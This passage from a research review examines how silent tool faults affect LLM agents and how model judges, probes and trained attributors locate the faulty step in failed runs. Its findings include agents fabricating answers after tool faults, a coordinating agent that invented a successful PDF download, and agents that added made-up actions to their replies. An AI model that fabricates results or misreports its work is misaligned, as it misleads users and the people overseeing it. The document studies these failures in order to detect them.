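Telling agents to be more suspicious can make them less accurate when their tools work. When Yang and colleagues told six models to compare search results with their own knowledge, the rate at which the models adopted wrong results fell from 75.4% to 67.6%, but their accuracy with correct results also fell, from 94.2% to 90.9%. Telling the models to verify conflicting results with more tool calls reduced the adoption rate less, to 70.0%, but left accuracy at 94.2%. A test that includes only broken tools would favour the first instruction because it would miss the drop in accuracy.

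### What a fair test needs

A fair test starts with a control run on the same task with no fault. Agents in Kraishan's study reported a problem in 26.8% of trials in which the tool had worked. If they would have raised the alarm that often regardless of the fault, the corrected detection rate for silent faults is

(0.588 − 0.268) / (1 − 0.268) = 0.44.

The same correction gives 0.88 for loud faults, which widens the gap between loud and silent faults from 33 to 44 points. In the controls, two fault-free runs of the same task left the environment in the same state only 63.3% of the time. After a silent fault, 60.4% of runs matched a fault-free run, which is within ordinary variation. Silent faults can still do harm, because a wrong value that the agent only reads can spoil its report without changing any files or bookings.

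The main results of Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford cover only the faulted runs, so they don't show how many wrong answers the same agents would have asserted with every tool working.

The test also needs proof that the fault fired, because an agent may never call the broken tool. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, the fault did not fire in 118 of the 2,100 runs. The partial-data fault fired in 307 of its 324 runs but changed nothing in 84 of them, for instance because the tool had returned only one row. That leaves 223 runs in which the agent received degraded data. If every fabricated answer came from those runs, the fabrication rate among them would be about 56% instead of 38.3%. Tao and Yin separately report how often the corruption reached the agent. With the smolagents harness, it did so in 74% of runs, and success fell by 39 points overall. If the other runs were unaffected, success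 fell by about 53 points in the runs that received bad data.

Kraishan leaves out runs without a fault. This keeps them from diluting the results, but it makes the sample depend on the agent's choices. For example, a missing tool affected only the 71% of trials in which the agent tried to use it.

The last requirement is to know how often a person would catch the same faults. People checked tasks and labels in the experiments described here, but none of the reported results include this rate. Without that rate, it is hard to say whether an agent that catches 44% of silent faults is careless or doing about as well as anyone could. Suppose nine in ten analysts noticed that March had only 20 rows, but only one in ten noticed that a store's sales were 25% too high. It would then be reasonable to expect the agent to catch the missing rows, but not to blame it for accepting the wrong sales figure.

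The analysts would have to see the same messages and tool results as the agent, with faulty and clean runs mixed together and no hint that anything was wrong. They would probably miss many of the faults. Kraishan points to research on automation in which human operators accepted wrong output because nothing in its presentation suggested a problem.

### What the experiments leave out

None of these experiments measures how often silent faults occur in ordinary use. The researchers inserted the faults themselves, so a cautious agent looks better than it might in practice. Suppose a silent fault affects 10 of every 1,000 results. At Kraishan's rates, agents would flag about 6 of the 10 bad results and about 265 of the 990 good ones, so only roughly 2% of their warnings would be right, and users would soon stop reading them.

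Most of the studies also don't record whether the evidence could have revealed the fault. The study by He and colleagues does, but it covers only four faults in two simulated businesses and screens out undetectable cases. The other studies' error rates may include both agents that overlooked an obvious contradiction and agents that could not have known about the fault, so they don't measure how often the agent was to blame.

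The injected faults are mostly simple and artificial, and a single altered reply is easier to study than a database that has been slightly wrong for months. The tested models also become outdated quickly. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford used Claude Opus 5.5 to grade answers, but Claude Haiku 4.5 was the only Claude model among their agents. Yang and colleagues tested four stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, on a subset of their search questions. All four adopted plausible wrong answers about half the time, and abandoned answers they had gotten right without the tool in 33% to 40% of cases.

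## Finding the faulty step with a model judge

Once a team has set aside invalid runs and checked the task, somebody has to read the trajectory and find the step that went wrong. This is slow by hand, as Barke and colleagues found with their 170 runs, so a language model can do it instead, acting as a model judge. Researchers score the judge on agent accuracy, the share of failed runs in which it names the agent that human annotators blamed, and on step accuracy, the share in which it names the exact step they labelled. A judge often gets the agent right and the step wrong, because one agent can take dozens of steps in a run.

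### Three ways to read the record

Zhang and colleagues tested three procedures on Who&When, their dataset of 184 failed runs. Of these, 126 come from teams of agents that an algorithm assembled and have at most ten steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One and are mostly longer, with 5 to 130 steps.

In the simplest procedure, the judge receives the question and the whole record in one prompt and names the agent and the step at fault. In the step-by-step procedure, the judge receives the steps one at a time and stops at the first one it thinks contains a mistake. In binary search, the judge decides which half of the record contains the mistake, receives only that half, and repeats this until one step is left. The table gives the results with GPT-4o as the judge, in percent, averaged over tests with and without the correct answer to the question.

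| Procedure | Agent, short runs | Step, short runs | Agent, long runs | Step, long runs | Tokens per long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole record at once | 52.7 | 13.0 | 54.3 | 4.4 | 17,106 |
| Step by step | 30.6 | 20.4 | 33.6 | 7.9 | 87,720 |
| Binary search | 37.1 | 20.3 | 44.0 | 6.9 | 34,659 |
| Random guess | 29.1 | 19.1 | 12.0 | 4.2 | – |

The judge that read the whole record had the best 2025 result for finding the faulty agent, 53.5% averaged over short and long runs, but it found the faulty step only 8.7% of the time, which is worse than guessing (11.6%). The step-by-step judge had the best result for finding the faulty step, 14.2%, but it found the faulty agent only 32.1% of the time.

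A judge given the whole run at once can use the outcome, but has to pick out one step from a long text. A step-by-step judge examines each step closely, but has to assess early steps without the later ones that show whether the agents recovered. In the quarterly sales run, it would have to assess the 100 rows at step 2 without seeing that the agent later ignored its own count. Combining the two procedures, by first choosing an agent and then checking only that agent's steps, raised step accuracy on long runs to 12.3% and used about 149,000 tokens per run. The accuracy of all three procedures fell to nearly zero on runs of 93 to 130 steps.

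The judges were better at identifying which agent in a system failed most often than at diagnosing a single run. On the long runs, all three procedures most often blamed the same agent that the annotators most often blamed. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because a judge that always blamed the busiest agent might also match the annotators.

### Scores from newer models

Step accuracy has risen a great deal since then. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested several newer models on Who&When, with these results in percent:

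| Judge | Agent, short runs | Step, short runs | Agent, long runs | Step, long runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7 | 50.8 | 82.1 | 35.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9 | 46.0 | 78.6 | 39.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.1 | 42.9 | 67.9 | 28.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1 | 52.4 | 67.9 | 35.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9 | 50.8 | 57.1 | 25.0 |

These percentages are consistent with a small test of 63 short runs and 28 long ones, about half of the benchmark, so Opus 5 named the right step in 32 short runs and 10 long ones. The 95% confidence interval for 10 out of 28 is about 21% to 54%, which includes GPT-5.6 Sol's seven out of 28 (25%). Opus 4.8 beat Opus 5 on long runs by a single run. The table shows that the newer models are far better than GPT-4o was, but the test is too small to rank them against each other.

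Other recent tests with the same benchmark gave lower scores. In *ReCast*'s tests, GPT-5.6 Luna, reading step by step, scored 32.0% on short runs and 19.0% on long ones. Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, ran three models from 2026 (GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max) on all 184 runs. Step accuracy was 15% to 18% when the judge read the whole record, 22% to 27% when it read step by step, and 32% to 38% when it used binary search. Much of the difference from Zheng and colleagues' scores is probably due to the models, but they also reached the Claude and GPT models through the developer kit of the coding assistant Cursor, which may have affected the results.

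Judges often come close to the labelled step without naming it. When GLM-5.2 read the whole record, Deng and colleagues found that it named the exact step 17.9% of the time, came within one step 46.7% of the time, and came within three 68.5% of the time. A near miss is good enough for a developer who will read the surrounding steps anyway, but it doesn't reliably separate tool faults from the model's mistakes, because a bad tool result and the agent's misuse of it are usually close together. In the sales run, the tool dropped rows at step 2 and the agent added up the remaining rows at step 4, so a judge allowed to be off by three steps would be marked correct for naming either one.

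### Why judges answer badly

The visible errors in a failed run tend to come after the mistake that caused them. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, call this downstream contamination. Suppose an agent passes a plausible but wrong argument to a tool, gets an error, and retries, producing more errors. A method that scores each step separately will tend to choose the last retry as the faulty step, because it looks much worse than the original call. The method can therefore blame tool errors for a mistake the model made earlier.

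Deng and colleagues try to correct for this by having a model map each step to the earlier steps whose content it used. In one Who&When run, the question was how many films two rankings had in common. A web agent retrieved a table at step 12, an assistant compared the rankings at step 16, and step 19 gave the answer as five instead of six. The assistant had left out *Demon Slayer*, which the table listed in tenth place, so the fault was at step 16 and the retrieved table was fine. With this map, step accuracy over the whole benchmark rose to between 48.9% and 52.7%, depending on the model.

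Zheng and colleagues looked for a different explanation: that the model has the information but doesn't use it in its answer. They tested this with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes as it reads). For each step they took the activations x at the step's last token, standardized them, and trained a score

s(x) = wᵀx + b

to be high for the labelled faulty step and low for the others. The probe's answer for a new run is the step with the highest score. On seven open models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the probes beat the best of three prompting methods on both short and long runs. For Qwen 7B on short runs, step accuracy was 47.6% with a probe and 14.3% with the best prompt.

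Their second method, grafting, tries to get this information into the answer through attention heads, the parts of a model that control how much each piece of earlier text contributes to what comes next. Some heads concentrate on the faulty step when the model is about to answer, and others have the most influence on which step number it outputs. Zheng and colleagues identify both kinds on labelled training runs. On a new run, the method uses the first group's attention to pick a step, then adjusts the second group's values to favour it. Step accuracy was higher than with the best prompt in all 14 combinations of model and subset. For Qwen 0.5B, it rose from 23.8% to 38.1% on short runs and from 10.7% to 28.6% on long ones. Agent accuracy sometimes fell. For Qwen 7B on long runs, it was 64.3% with the best prompt and 32.1% with grafting.

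Zheng and colleagues conclude that judge models encode more information about the faulty step than their answers show, but the evidence is mixed. The probes were trained on labelled runs from the same benchmark, so they could have picked up the annotators' habits, such as which agents and which parts of a run they tended to blame. The prompted models had no such examples. Each model also has several dozen places to attach a probe, two per layer. With only 28 long runs, the best place could look good by luck if it was chosen by its score on the test runs. Grafting is somewhat better evidence because its signal comes from the model's own attention, though finding the right heads required labels. Neither method has been tried on a large model. The prompted Opus 5 already does slightly better on short runs than any of the small models' probes, and it's unclear from these results whether it also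 encodes more than its answers show.

### Attributors trained for the job

If prompting leaves information unused, training a model specifically for attribution might recover it. *AgenTracer* (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on labels made by replaying runs with corrections and by injecting faults. According to *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026), AgenTracer's training started from Qwen3-8B and used about 2,500 failed runs with labelled steps. The trained model beat Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet on Who&When by up to 18.18%.

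Later methods for finding the faulty step mostly use a frozen model's activations instead of generating an explanation. *ReCast* trains a small network on the activations of Qwen3.5-27B. SOAP, the method of Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues, needs no labelled steps for its main signal. It learns what steps usually look like across a set of failed runs, scores each new step by how far it departs from that pattern, and passes part of a later step's score back to the earlier steps it drew on. OAT, from *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026), trains only on successful runs and looks for steps that deviate from those runs. The table gives step accuracy on Who&When, in percent.

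| Attributor | Main training data | Short runs | Long runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgenTracer | Failures with labelled steps | 37.3 | 20.7 |
| ReCast | Failures with labelled steps, and successes | 45.4 | 33.3 |
| SOAP | Failures without labelled steps | 47.6 | 34.5 |
| OAT | Successes | 9.7 to 16.7 | 5.2 to 10.1 |

The range for OAT comes from two reruns by teams with competing methods, so it may understate what OAT can do. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues used the labels on a fifth of the runs to choose SOAP's settings, so it isn't entirely label-free either. Still, SOAP with a 9-billion-parameter model does about as well as Opus 5 with a prompt, and a team can run a model of that size on its own machines.

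These attributors may not carry over to a new system. ReCast scored 91.4% on Who&When Pro, a successor benchmark with deliberately inserted errors, after training on other tasks from that benchmark. When it was trained on separate data and tested on the original Who&When, it scored 45.4% and 33.3%. Inserted errors may also be easier to find, since a plain prompt with GLM-5.2 scores 69.7% on a sample of Who&When Pro and 17.9% on Who&When. Before using an attributor, a team should test it on some of its own runs that people have labelled, though those labels can be wrong too.

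### Giving the judge evidence to work with

AgentRx, the method of Barke and colleagues, also uses a prompted judge but prepares evidence for it. It converts logs from different systems into a common format that records each step's agent, tool calls and outputs. A language model then writes constraints, conditions that a correct run should satisfy. It writes some once, from the tools' descriptions and any written policy, and others at each step, from the task and the record so far. Each constraint includes a rule for when it applies.

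AgentRx uses code to check mechanical constraints and a language model to check the rest, such as whether the user had confirmed a cancellation before the agent made it. In one τ-bench run, the agent looked up a product and told the customer there were 11 T-shirt options. AgentRx wrote a constraint that recounted the options in the tool's reply, and the count didn't match. AgentRx records each violation with the step number and the evidence. The judge then receives the task, the record of the run, the violations and a checklist of categories, and names the first step whose violations are enough to explain the failure. It can dismiss a violation that seems harmless in context.

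The table compares AgentRx with a plain judge that is given the record and the categories but no violations. GPT-5 was the judge in both cases, and the figures are percentages averaged over three attempts.

| Runs | Step, plain judge | Step, AgentRx | Category, plain judge | Category, AgentRx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench (39) | 29.9 | 42.7 | 30.8 | 47.0 |
| Flash (42) | 80.2 | 82.5 | 58.7 | 65.9 |
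| Magentic-One (44) | 32.6 | 36.4 | 35.6 | 46.2 |
| Earlier collections (45) | 51.9 | 61.5 | 46.7 | 59.3 |

On τ-bench, the gain in step accuracy is about five more runs out of 39. On Flash it is about one run out of 42, and that gain came from the checklist without any violations. Barke and colleagues report the best of several configurations for each set of runs, which makes the method look slightly better than it is. Their headline figure is an average improvement of 75% in step accuracy over an adapted version of the Who&When judge. On τ-bench that judge scored 18.8%, well below the plain GPT-5 judge.

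The gains also depend on the judge. With OpenAI's o3, step accuracy rose from 29.1% to 34.2% on τ-bench but fell from 34.1% to 33.3% on Magentic-One. Deng and colleagues ran AgentRx on Who&When with their three models and measured 36% to 40%, more than double the result for the judge that read the whole record at once. Binary search was only one to seven points behind AgentRx.

A plain judgement costs $0.05 per run. AgentRx costs $0.18 when it writes all its constraints at once, and 81% of that goes on the constraints. Diagnosing all 170 runs this way would cost about $31, compared with 62.5 hours of human reading. On τ-bench, this version reached 42.7%, the same as the step-by-step version. On the runs from earlier collections, however, adding the constraint violations it found to the judge's input did not improve step accuracy, which was 51.9% for the plain judge, 47.4% with the violations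 alone and 50.4% with the violations and the checklist.

### Was it the tool or the model?

To decide whether to repair a tool or improve the model, a developer needs to know the category of the failure as well as the faulty step. Barke and colleagues report the judge's accuracy by category for τ-bench, and one of the largest gains is for system failures, in which a tool or service is unreachable. The judge recognized 0% of these with the checklist alone and 66.7% when the violations were added.

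However, only one of the 39 runs has that label. The judge read it three times, so the improvement is from zero correct answers out of three to two. That is almost no evidence of how often the method would recognize a broken tool.

Annotators traced 16 of the 39 failures at least partly to something other than the agent, in most cases missing information from the user. The judge read each failure three times, and when given the violations it got the category right in 2 of 48 readings of these failures. For the 23 failures that annotators attributed to the agent, it was right in 51 of 69 readings, or 74%. The published accuracies don't show which labels the judge chose when it was wrong, but Barke and colleagues say that without violations it used failure to follow instructions, one of the agent's categories, as a catch-all.

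Evidence can also mislead the judge. In a run from Flash, whose agents diagnose cloud incidents, a Kusto database query failed because of a problem with the service's endpoint, so the correct label was system failure. AgentRx had written many constraints about whether the agent used the predefined queries and chose the right cluster. Violations of these constraints filled the log and pointed the judge towards a bad tool call. The method is prone to this because tool descriptions and policies mostly lead to rules about what the agent should do. Barke and colleagues offer an optional stage in which a model removes constraints that are probably false alarms.

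The evidence in a log can also be mixed. One published Flash run labelled a system failure contains both a failed connection and a syntax error in the query at the same step. Fixing the connection alone might not have made that run succeed.

In a Magentic-One run, the judge made the opposite mistake. The coordinating agent had made up the successful download of a PDF and planned around it. Much later, at step 51, a safety filter blocked a request, and AgentRx's checklist led the judge to blame the filter. A developer following that judgment would have looked for a fault in the environment rather than in the model.

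Judges are worse at naming the type of error than at finding the step where it occurred, even when the step is easy to find. On the 300 Who&When Pro runs that Deng and colleagues sampled, the three basic procedures found the exact step 64% to 72% of the time but named the right type of error 24% to 28% of the time. Their own method named the right type 34% to 41% of the time.

All of this concerns faults that leave some trace in the record. If the sales agent never counts its 100 rows, a constraint could still catch the problem by checking for 120 rows (40 stores times three months), if the model writes one. AgentRx would then record a violation at step 2, but it has no category for a silent tool fault. A team that uses such a judge should add one, or the judge will have to put the failure in another category.

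### Judges that see only the outcome

Some teams use a cheaper judge that reads only the user's request and the agent's final reply. It can't tell a bad tool from bad reasoning, because both can lead to the same final answer, such as $3.92 million. It may also be unable to detect that anything went wrong, and *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) shows how ordinary accuracy figures can hide this.

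The test uses a simulated customer-support desk. A fixed script handles 100 cases correctly, and the experiment then makes 300 faulty runs by changing one thing in a correct run, such as issuing a refund without first checking that the customer is eligible. Four of the six types of fault leave the final reply exactly as it was. On these, a judge with 14 billion parameters that saw only the request and reply flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs, depending on the type. That looks like partial success, but it flagged the matching correct runs just as often, because its input was identical. Mohammadi therefore subtracts one rate from the other:

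Δ = (share of faulty runs flagged) − (share of their correct originals flagged).

For those four types, Δ was zero. When the same model received every step and instructions to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 correct runs, so Δ was 1. The instructions mattered as well as the input, since Δ was 0.69 for a judge that saw every step but had to assess only the final reply.

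In another type of fault, the agent followed the procedure but added an invented statement to its reply, such as that it had cancelled a subscription nobody had mentioned. The step-checking judge caught one of the four invented statements every time, but caught the other three only once in 42 attempts combined. It also mislabeled 29% of the faults it detected. The agent caused all of the faults, so the experiment doesn't show whether this judge could recognize a broken tool.

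The step-checking judge did much worse on real mistakes. Mohammadi had a 14-billion-parameter model handle 60 cases itself, and a rule checker found 13 failures, in all of which the agent stopped too early. The step-checking judge flagged six of the 13, along with four of the 47 runs that the checker had passed. The judge that saw only the reply flagged 11 of the 13, but also 18 of the 47. It could catch these failures because stopping early changes what the agent tells the customer.

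## Testing the labels that judges are scored against

A judge's step accuracy depends on the labels as well as on the judge. When Zhang and colleagues introduced Who&When, the best method matched 14.2% of the labelled steps, and newer models still miss most of them in long runs. Either the judges are weak, or the labels mark only one of several defensible steps. A team should ignore a weak judge's answers, but if the labels are at fault, it may be discarding good ones.

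### When experts blame different steps

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that the labels are the main problem. Its benchmark, MP-Bench, contains 289 failed runs, 169 from Magentic-One and 120 from CaptainAgent, which assembles teams of agents automatically. Three specialists, each with at least five years of experience in AI, independently read every run and marked every step they thought had caused the failure. This took about 346 hours. Of the steps that at least one specialist marked, all three marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%.

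In and colleagues attribute the disagreement to differing views of how the agents should have worked. If one analyst expects a team to search the web first and another accepts starting with code, only the first will see a mistake in the step that wrote the code. But their annotators also had no rule for what should count and could mark as many steps as they liked. Someone who marks six steps in a run will disagree with someone who marks two, even if both think the same step mattered most. In the studies described earlier, annotators who shared a written rule agreed more, with kappas of 0.73 to 0.78 for the faulty step, so the 56.1% partly reflects the missing rule.

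People also agree more when the question is coarser. When Hu and colleagues asked people whether a failure came from the task or the agent, kappa was 0.929, and their best judge came close to that. So annotators can disagree about which step was responsible and still agree on whether the task or the agent was at fault.

MP-Bench replaces the single correct step with a ranked list, ordered by the share of annotators who marked each step. In and colleagues ran each judge three times, ranked its answers in the same way, and compared the two lists. The score adds up

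DCG = Σᵢ cᵢ / log₂(i + 1),

where cᵢ is the share of annotators who marked the step that the judge put in place i. Dividing by the same sum for the annotators' own ranking gives a score between 0 and 1, called nDCG. Suppose that all three annotators blame step 4 of the quarterly sales run and two also blame step 2. A judge that puts step 2 first and step 4 second scores (0.67 + 0.63) / (1 + 0.42) = 0.91. Under exact step accuracy, with step 4 as the label, its first choice would score zero.

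| Judge | Magentic-One (33 steps on average) | CaptainAgent (8 steps on average) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| o3-mini | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Random ranking | 0.24 | 0.42 |

These scores count only the first five places in each list. Most of the judges did far better than a random ranking, but the evidence doesn't fully support In and colleagues' conclusion that earlier pessimism came from the design of the benchmarks and not from the models. Compared with the first Who&When tests, they changed the labels, the scoring and the models all at once, so these results don't show how much each change contributed. The scoring is also generous, since a random ranking gets 0.42 on the short runs, and o3-mini did no better.

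On the long runs, pooling one answer each from GPT-4.1, GPT-oss-120B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.50, compared with 0.44 for three answers from Claude alone, on a version of the score that gives more weight to unanimous steps. Different models seem to identify different plausible causes.

### Failures with no verifiable decisive step

A label can avoid human opinion if the environment shows when a task became impossible. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, used τ-bench, whose grader compares the final state of a database with a target state. They replayed each failed run and checked, after every change the agent made to the database, whether the reference actions could still reach the target. The decisive step is the first change after which those actions could no longer reach it. For example, if an agent cancels the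 wrong booking and no tool can restore it, the cancellation is the decisive step.

Only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%) had a verified decisive step. In the others, the agent typically stopped early while the goal was still within reach, often by handing the customer to a human. Naagarajan and Streif labelled these failures by convention at the point where the agent gave up, which is nearly always at the end. A rule that always picks the last step then matched 67% to 96% of the labels on three sets of runs. On failures with a verified decisive step, the same rule's accuracy was near chance.

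The convention also made a competent judge look poor. On one set of airline runs, Mistral-Small-24B matched 41% of the labels, while the last-step rule matched 88%. When Naagarajan and Streif told the model that the decisive step of an abandoned task is the step where the agent gives up, it matched 85%, so most of its errors had come from using a different definition of that step. On a second set of airline runs, the same hint raised its match rate from 5% to 31%, still well below the rule's 67%, so the definition does not explain all of its errors.

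The 11.1% figure doesn't apply to other agents and tasks. For the same agent, the share of failures with a verifiable decisive step was 36.4% on airline tasks and 2.3% on retail tasks. For GPT-4.1 on the telecom tasks of τ²-bench, it was 87.4%. The test also detects only changes that cannot be undone. The sales agent only reads data, so its run has no decisive step by this test, even though adding up the rows after counting 40, 40 and 20 was a mistake.

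Who&When is less vulnerable to position rules. Always naming the last step is right in 12% of its long runs, and always naming the first step is right in 16% of its short ones. The best published results that Naagarajan and Streif cite are 28% on the long runs and 52% on the short ones, so those systems must be using something in the record. Others may not be, since a published method that Naagarajan and Streif ran with its official code scored 15.1% on the short runs, slightly less than always naming the first step.

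### The chance of success at each step

An agent's prospects usually worsen before a task becomes impossible, and Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, found a way to measure this. They restore a failed run to its state after step t, let the agent continue many times, and count how often it succeeds. This estimates the prefix value,

V(hₜ) = P(success | hₜ),

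where hₜ is everything that has happened up to and including step t. The drop at step t is

Δₜ = V(hₜ₋₁) − V(hₜ).

V is zero at the end of a failed run, so the drops in V add up to the agent's starting chance of success. Dividing a step's drop by that starting chance gives that step's share of the loss. Here is an example for the sales run, with invented numbers and a starting chance of 0.60.

| Step | Chance of success afterwards | Drop | Share of the loss |
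|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reads the table's description | 0.60 | 0 | 0% |
| 2. Requests the quarter and receives 100 of 120 rows | 0.30 | 0.30 | 50% |
| 3. Counts 40, 40 and 20 | 0.45 | −0.15 | −25% |
| 4. Adds up the net column anyway | 0.05 | 0.40 | 67% |
| 5. Reports $3.92 million | 0 | 0.05 | 8% |

Counting the rows raises the agent's chance of success, because on some attempts it would notice that March has too few rows and query again. Step 4 has the largest drop, so it is the decisive step under this definition. The curve would not show whether the drop at step 2 came from the agent's query or the tool's reply, because hₜ includes both.

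Shen and colleagues ran an agent based on Qwen3.6-27B eight times on each of 150 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They built curves for 47 of the failed runs from tasks that the agent had solved two to six times, using an average of 331 restarts per run. Four OpenAI models then looked for the first mistake in each of the 47 runs, following the rubric of Rahman and colleagues. They named a mistake 162 times and answered "no mistake" 26 times.

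At 107 of the 162 labels (66%), the agent's chance of success did not drop. Seven of the 188 answers named the decisive step. Some labels came before it and others after, including 43 that came when the agent was already almost certain to fail. While working on a bug in matplotlib, a plotting library, the agent ran a file search at step 6 that led it to the wrong part of the code. It succeeded in 9 of 32 restarts from before that step and in none of 32 from after it. A search looks harmless in a transcript, and judges tended to mark the later step where the agent wrote out its wrong diagnosis or acted on it. Code edits made up 31% of the judges' labels but 6% of the decisive steps.

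All 162 labels came from models, so these results directly show only that model judges don't find the drop, not that answer keys miss it too. One software engineer also labelled 30 of the failed runs. Shen and colleagues could test ten steps from that set, and five showed no drop. Ten steps are too few to say much about human labels in general, but they give no reason to assume that human labels mark the drop reliably.

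A label can be right even where the curve is flat, because the curve compares each action with what the same agent usually does. If an agent sums the wrong column nine times out of ten, its chance of success is only 0.10 before it starts adding, so the drop when it makes the mistake can't exceed 0.10. An annotator would still call that step the mistake. The measurements are also noisy. Shen and colleagues tested most labelled steps with 16 restarts on each side, so a true fall from 0.5 to 0.4 would look like no drop about one time in three. In simulations, their full procedure found the exact decisive step only 28% of the time. Noise can't explain all the flat results, though, since only four of the 95 distinct steps they tested showed a drop of 0.2 or more.

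In 30 of the 47 runs, no single step accounted for as much as half of the loss. If a benchmark requires one step to be picked, the labels for runs like these will be somewhat arbitrary, however careful the annotators are.

The judges also performed poorly in ways unrelated to the curves. The two newest, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, each reported a mistake in eight of ten successful runs. Some of those mistakes may be real, since the rubric allows for mistakes the agent recovers from, but the engineer using the same rubric found one in only one run. GPT-5.5 and o3 gave the same answer in 21 of 57 runs. Restarting the agent wherever a judge placed the first mistake would have lowered its expected success by 3 to 8 percentage points, because the judges interrupted good runs and caught bad ones late. Restarting at the best point on the curve would have raised it from 44% to 57%.

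### Errors with a known cause

The most direct way to test a judge is to plant an error for it to find. In *Who&When Pro*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) replay a successful run exactly up to a chosen step, inject one error there, and let the agent continue. They keep the run only if it now fails. This produced 12,326 failures from 26 benchmarks, in text, images and video, each labeled with the agent, the step and the type of error.

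These labels are much more reliable than a reader's opinion, but some could be wrong. An agent's results vary between attempts, so some continuations might have failed even without the injected error. The error types listed in *ReCast* range from perception and reasoning to verification and coordination. All of them are the agent's own errors, so a good score wouldn't show that a judge can recognise a broken tool.

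Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, tested judges on two parts of the benchmark: 311 runs by ALFAgent, which plays a text game in 30 steps, and 916 runs by two systems that answer questions about videos. The table gives exact step accuracy in percent. The position rule picks the final step, except for ALFAgent, where it picks whichever of the last two steps did better on other tasks.

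| Input | GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 5 | o3 | Position rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text game, full record | 58.8 | 57.2 | 56.3 | 0.6 |
| Text game, without the agent's reasoning | 15.1 | 15.1 | 10.6 | 0.6 |
| Video | 59.8 | – | – | 63.3 |

On the text game the judges did far better than chance, which is about 3% for a 30-step run, but they still missed about four planted errors in ten. Some of these errors were simple. In one run the agent declared a book ready to be placed, although an earlier step had noted that the book was not there. A second defensible answer is hard to see in a case like that, so such misses count against the judges. On video, GPT-4.1 did slightly worse than a rule that ignores the video.

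Other parts of the benchmark are easier. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026), which describes a way of improving models and harnesses together, tests only on 1,750 multi-agent text runs. It leaves out the single-agent runs because judges already find nearly all the errors in them. An average over the whole benchmark would depend heavily on how many of the runs are easy.

### Injected and natural failures

A planted error can leave traces that a natural one would not. Xu and Gao trained a simple word-counting classifier to score each step without access to the task or the other steps, so it can't have compared the book claim with the earlier step. It still found the planted error in all 311 ALFAgent runs, and in 95.2% of 3,276 runs by another system, smolagents, using only the agent's reasoning.

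The error step is even easier to find in ALFAgent. The pipeline injects an error by adding an instruction to the model's prompt at one step, and the steps after it have no reasoning text. Choosing the last step that has reasoning text is therefore correct in 310 of the 311 runs.

Judges trained on these labels learned to depend on that pattern. Xu and Gao fine-tuned models of 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, which scored 99.7% to 100%, about 41 points above GPT-4.1. When Xu and Gao filled the empty steps after the error with plausible reasoning, the smaller model lost 98 to 99 points and the larger one lost 31 to 36. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had no such training, lost 4 and 9 points. The untrained judges' scores are therefore a fair guide to their ability, but a high score from a trained method may not be. Traces of the injection may partly explain why *ReCast*, after training on other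 tasks from Who&When Pro, did so much better there than on the original Who&When, although Xu and Gao did not test it.

They then compared the two kinds of failure directly on AFTraj, a benchmark with 108 injected errors and 55 natural ones. A method reads each run turn by turn and must flag the turn where the first mistake happens. The table gives the percentage of runs in which it flagged the right turn.

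| Method | Injected | Natural | Released mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier that reads one turn at a time | 65.7 | 20.0 | 50.3 |
| Probe on the activations of Qwen3-8B | 77.8 | 30.9 | 62.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.1 | 54.5 | 50.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63.9 | 54.5 | 60.7 |

GPT-4.1 ties with the one-turn classifier overall, but it scores 17.6 points lower on injected errors and 34.5 points higher on natural ones. The probe ranks first only if injected errors make up more than 63.0% of the test. They make up 66.3%, so a slightly smaller share would have put DeepSeek first. The overall ranking would be the wrong guide for a team that wants to diagnose its own agents, whose failures are all natural.

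Part of the difference may come from the subject matter, since every coding failure in AFTraj is injected and most failures by tool-using agents are natural. The gaps were smaller within the tool-using runs, and with only 68 such runs they could be due to chance. In a larger comparison of 468 tool-using failures, the words of a turn still helped locate injected errors but not natural ones.

The same table offers evidence on whether poor labels are the main reason for judges' low accuracy. If they were, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek should have done much better on injected errors, where the cause is known. DeepSeek did 9 points better, but GPT-4.1 did 6 points worse. The numbers are small, but they suggest that judges would still miss a large share of faulty steps even with perfect labels. The labels are most open to doubt for long runs that go wrong gradually and for tasks the agent abandoned.

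### Checking a reported accuracy

Claude Opus 5's 35.7% on the long runs of Who&When makes a good test case for reading such figures.

- Chance level. A random guess is right with probability 1/n in a run of n steps, and the chance level is the average of 1/n over the runs. For one run of 5 steps and one of 50 it is 11%, whereas using the average length of 27.5 steps would wrongly give 3.6%. On the long Who&When runs chance is about 4%, so Opus 5 is far above it.

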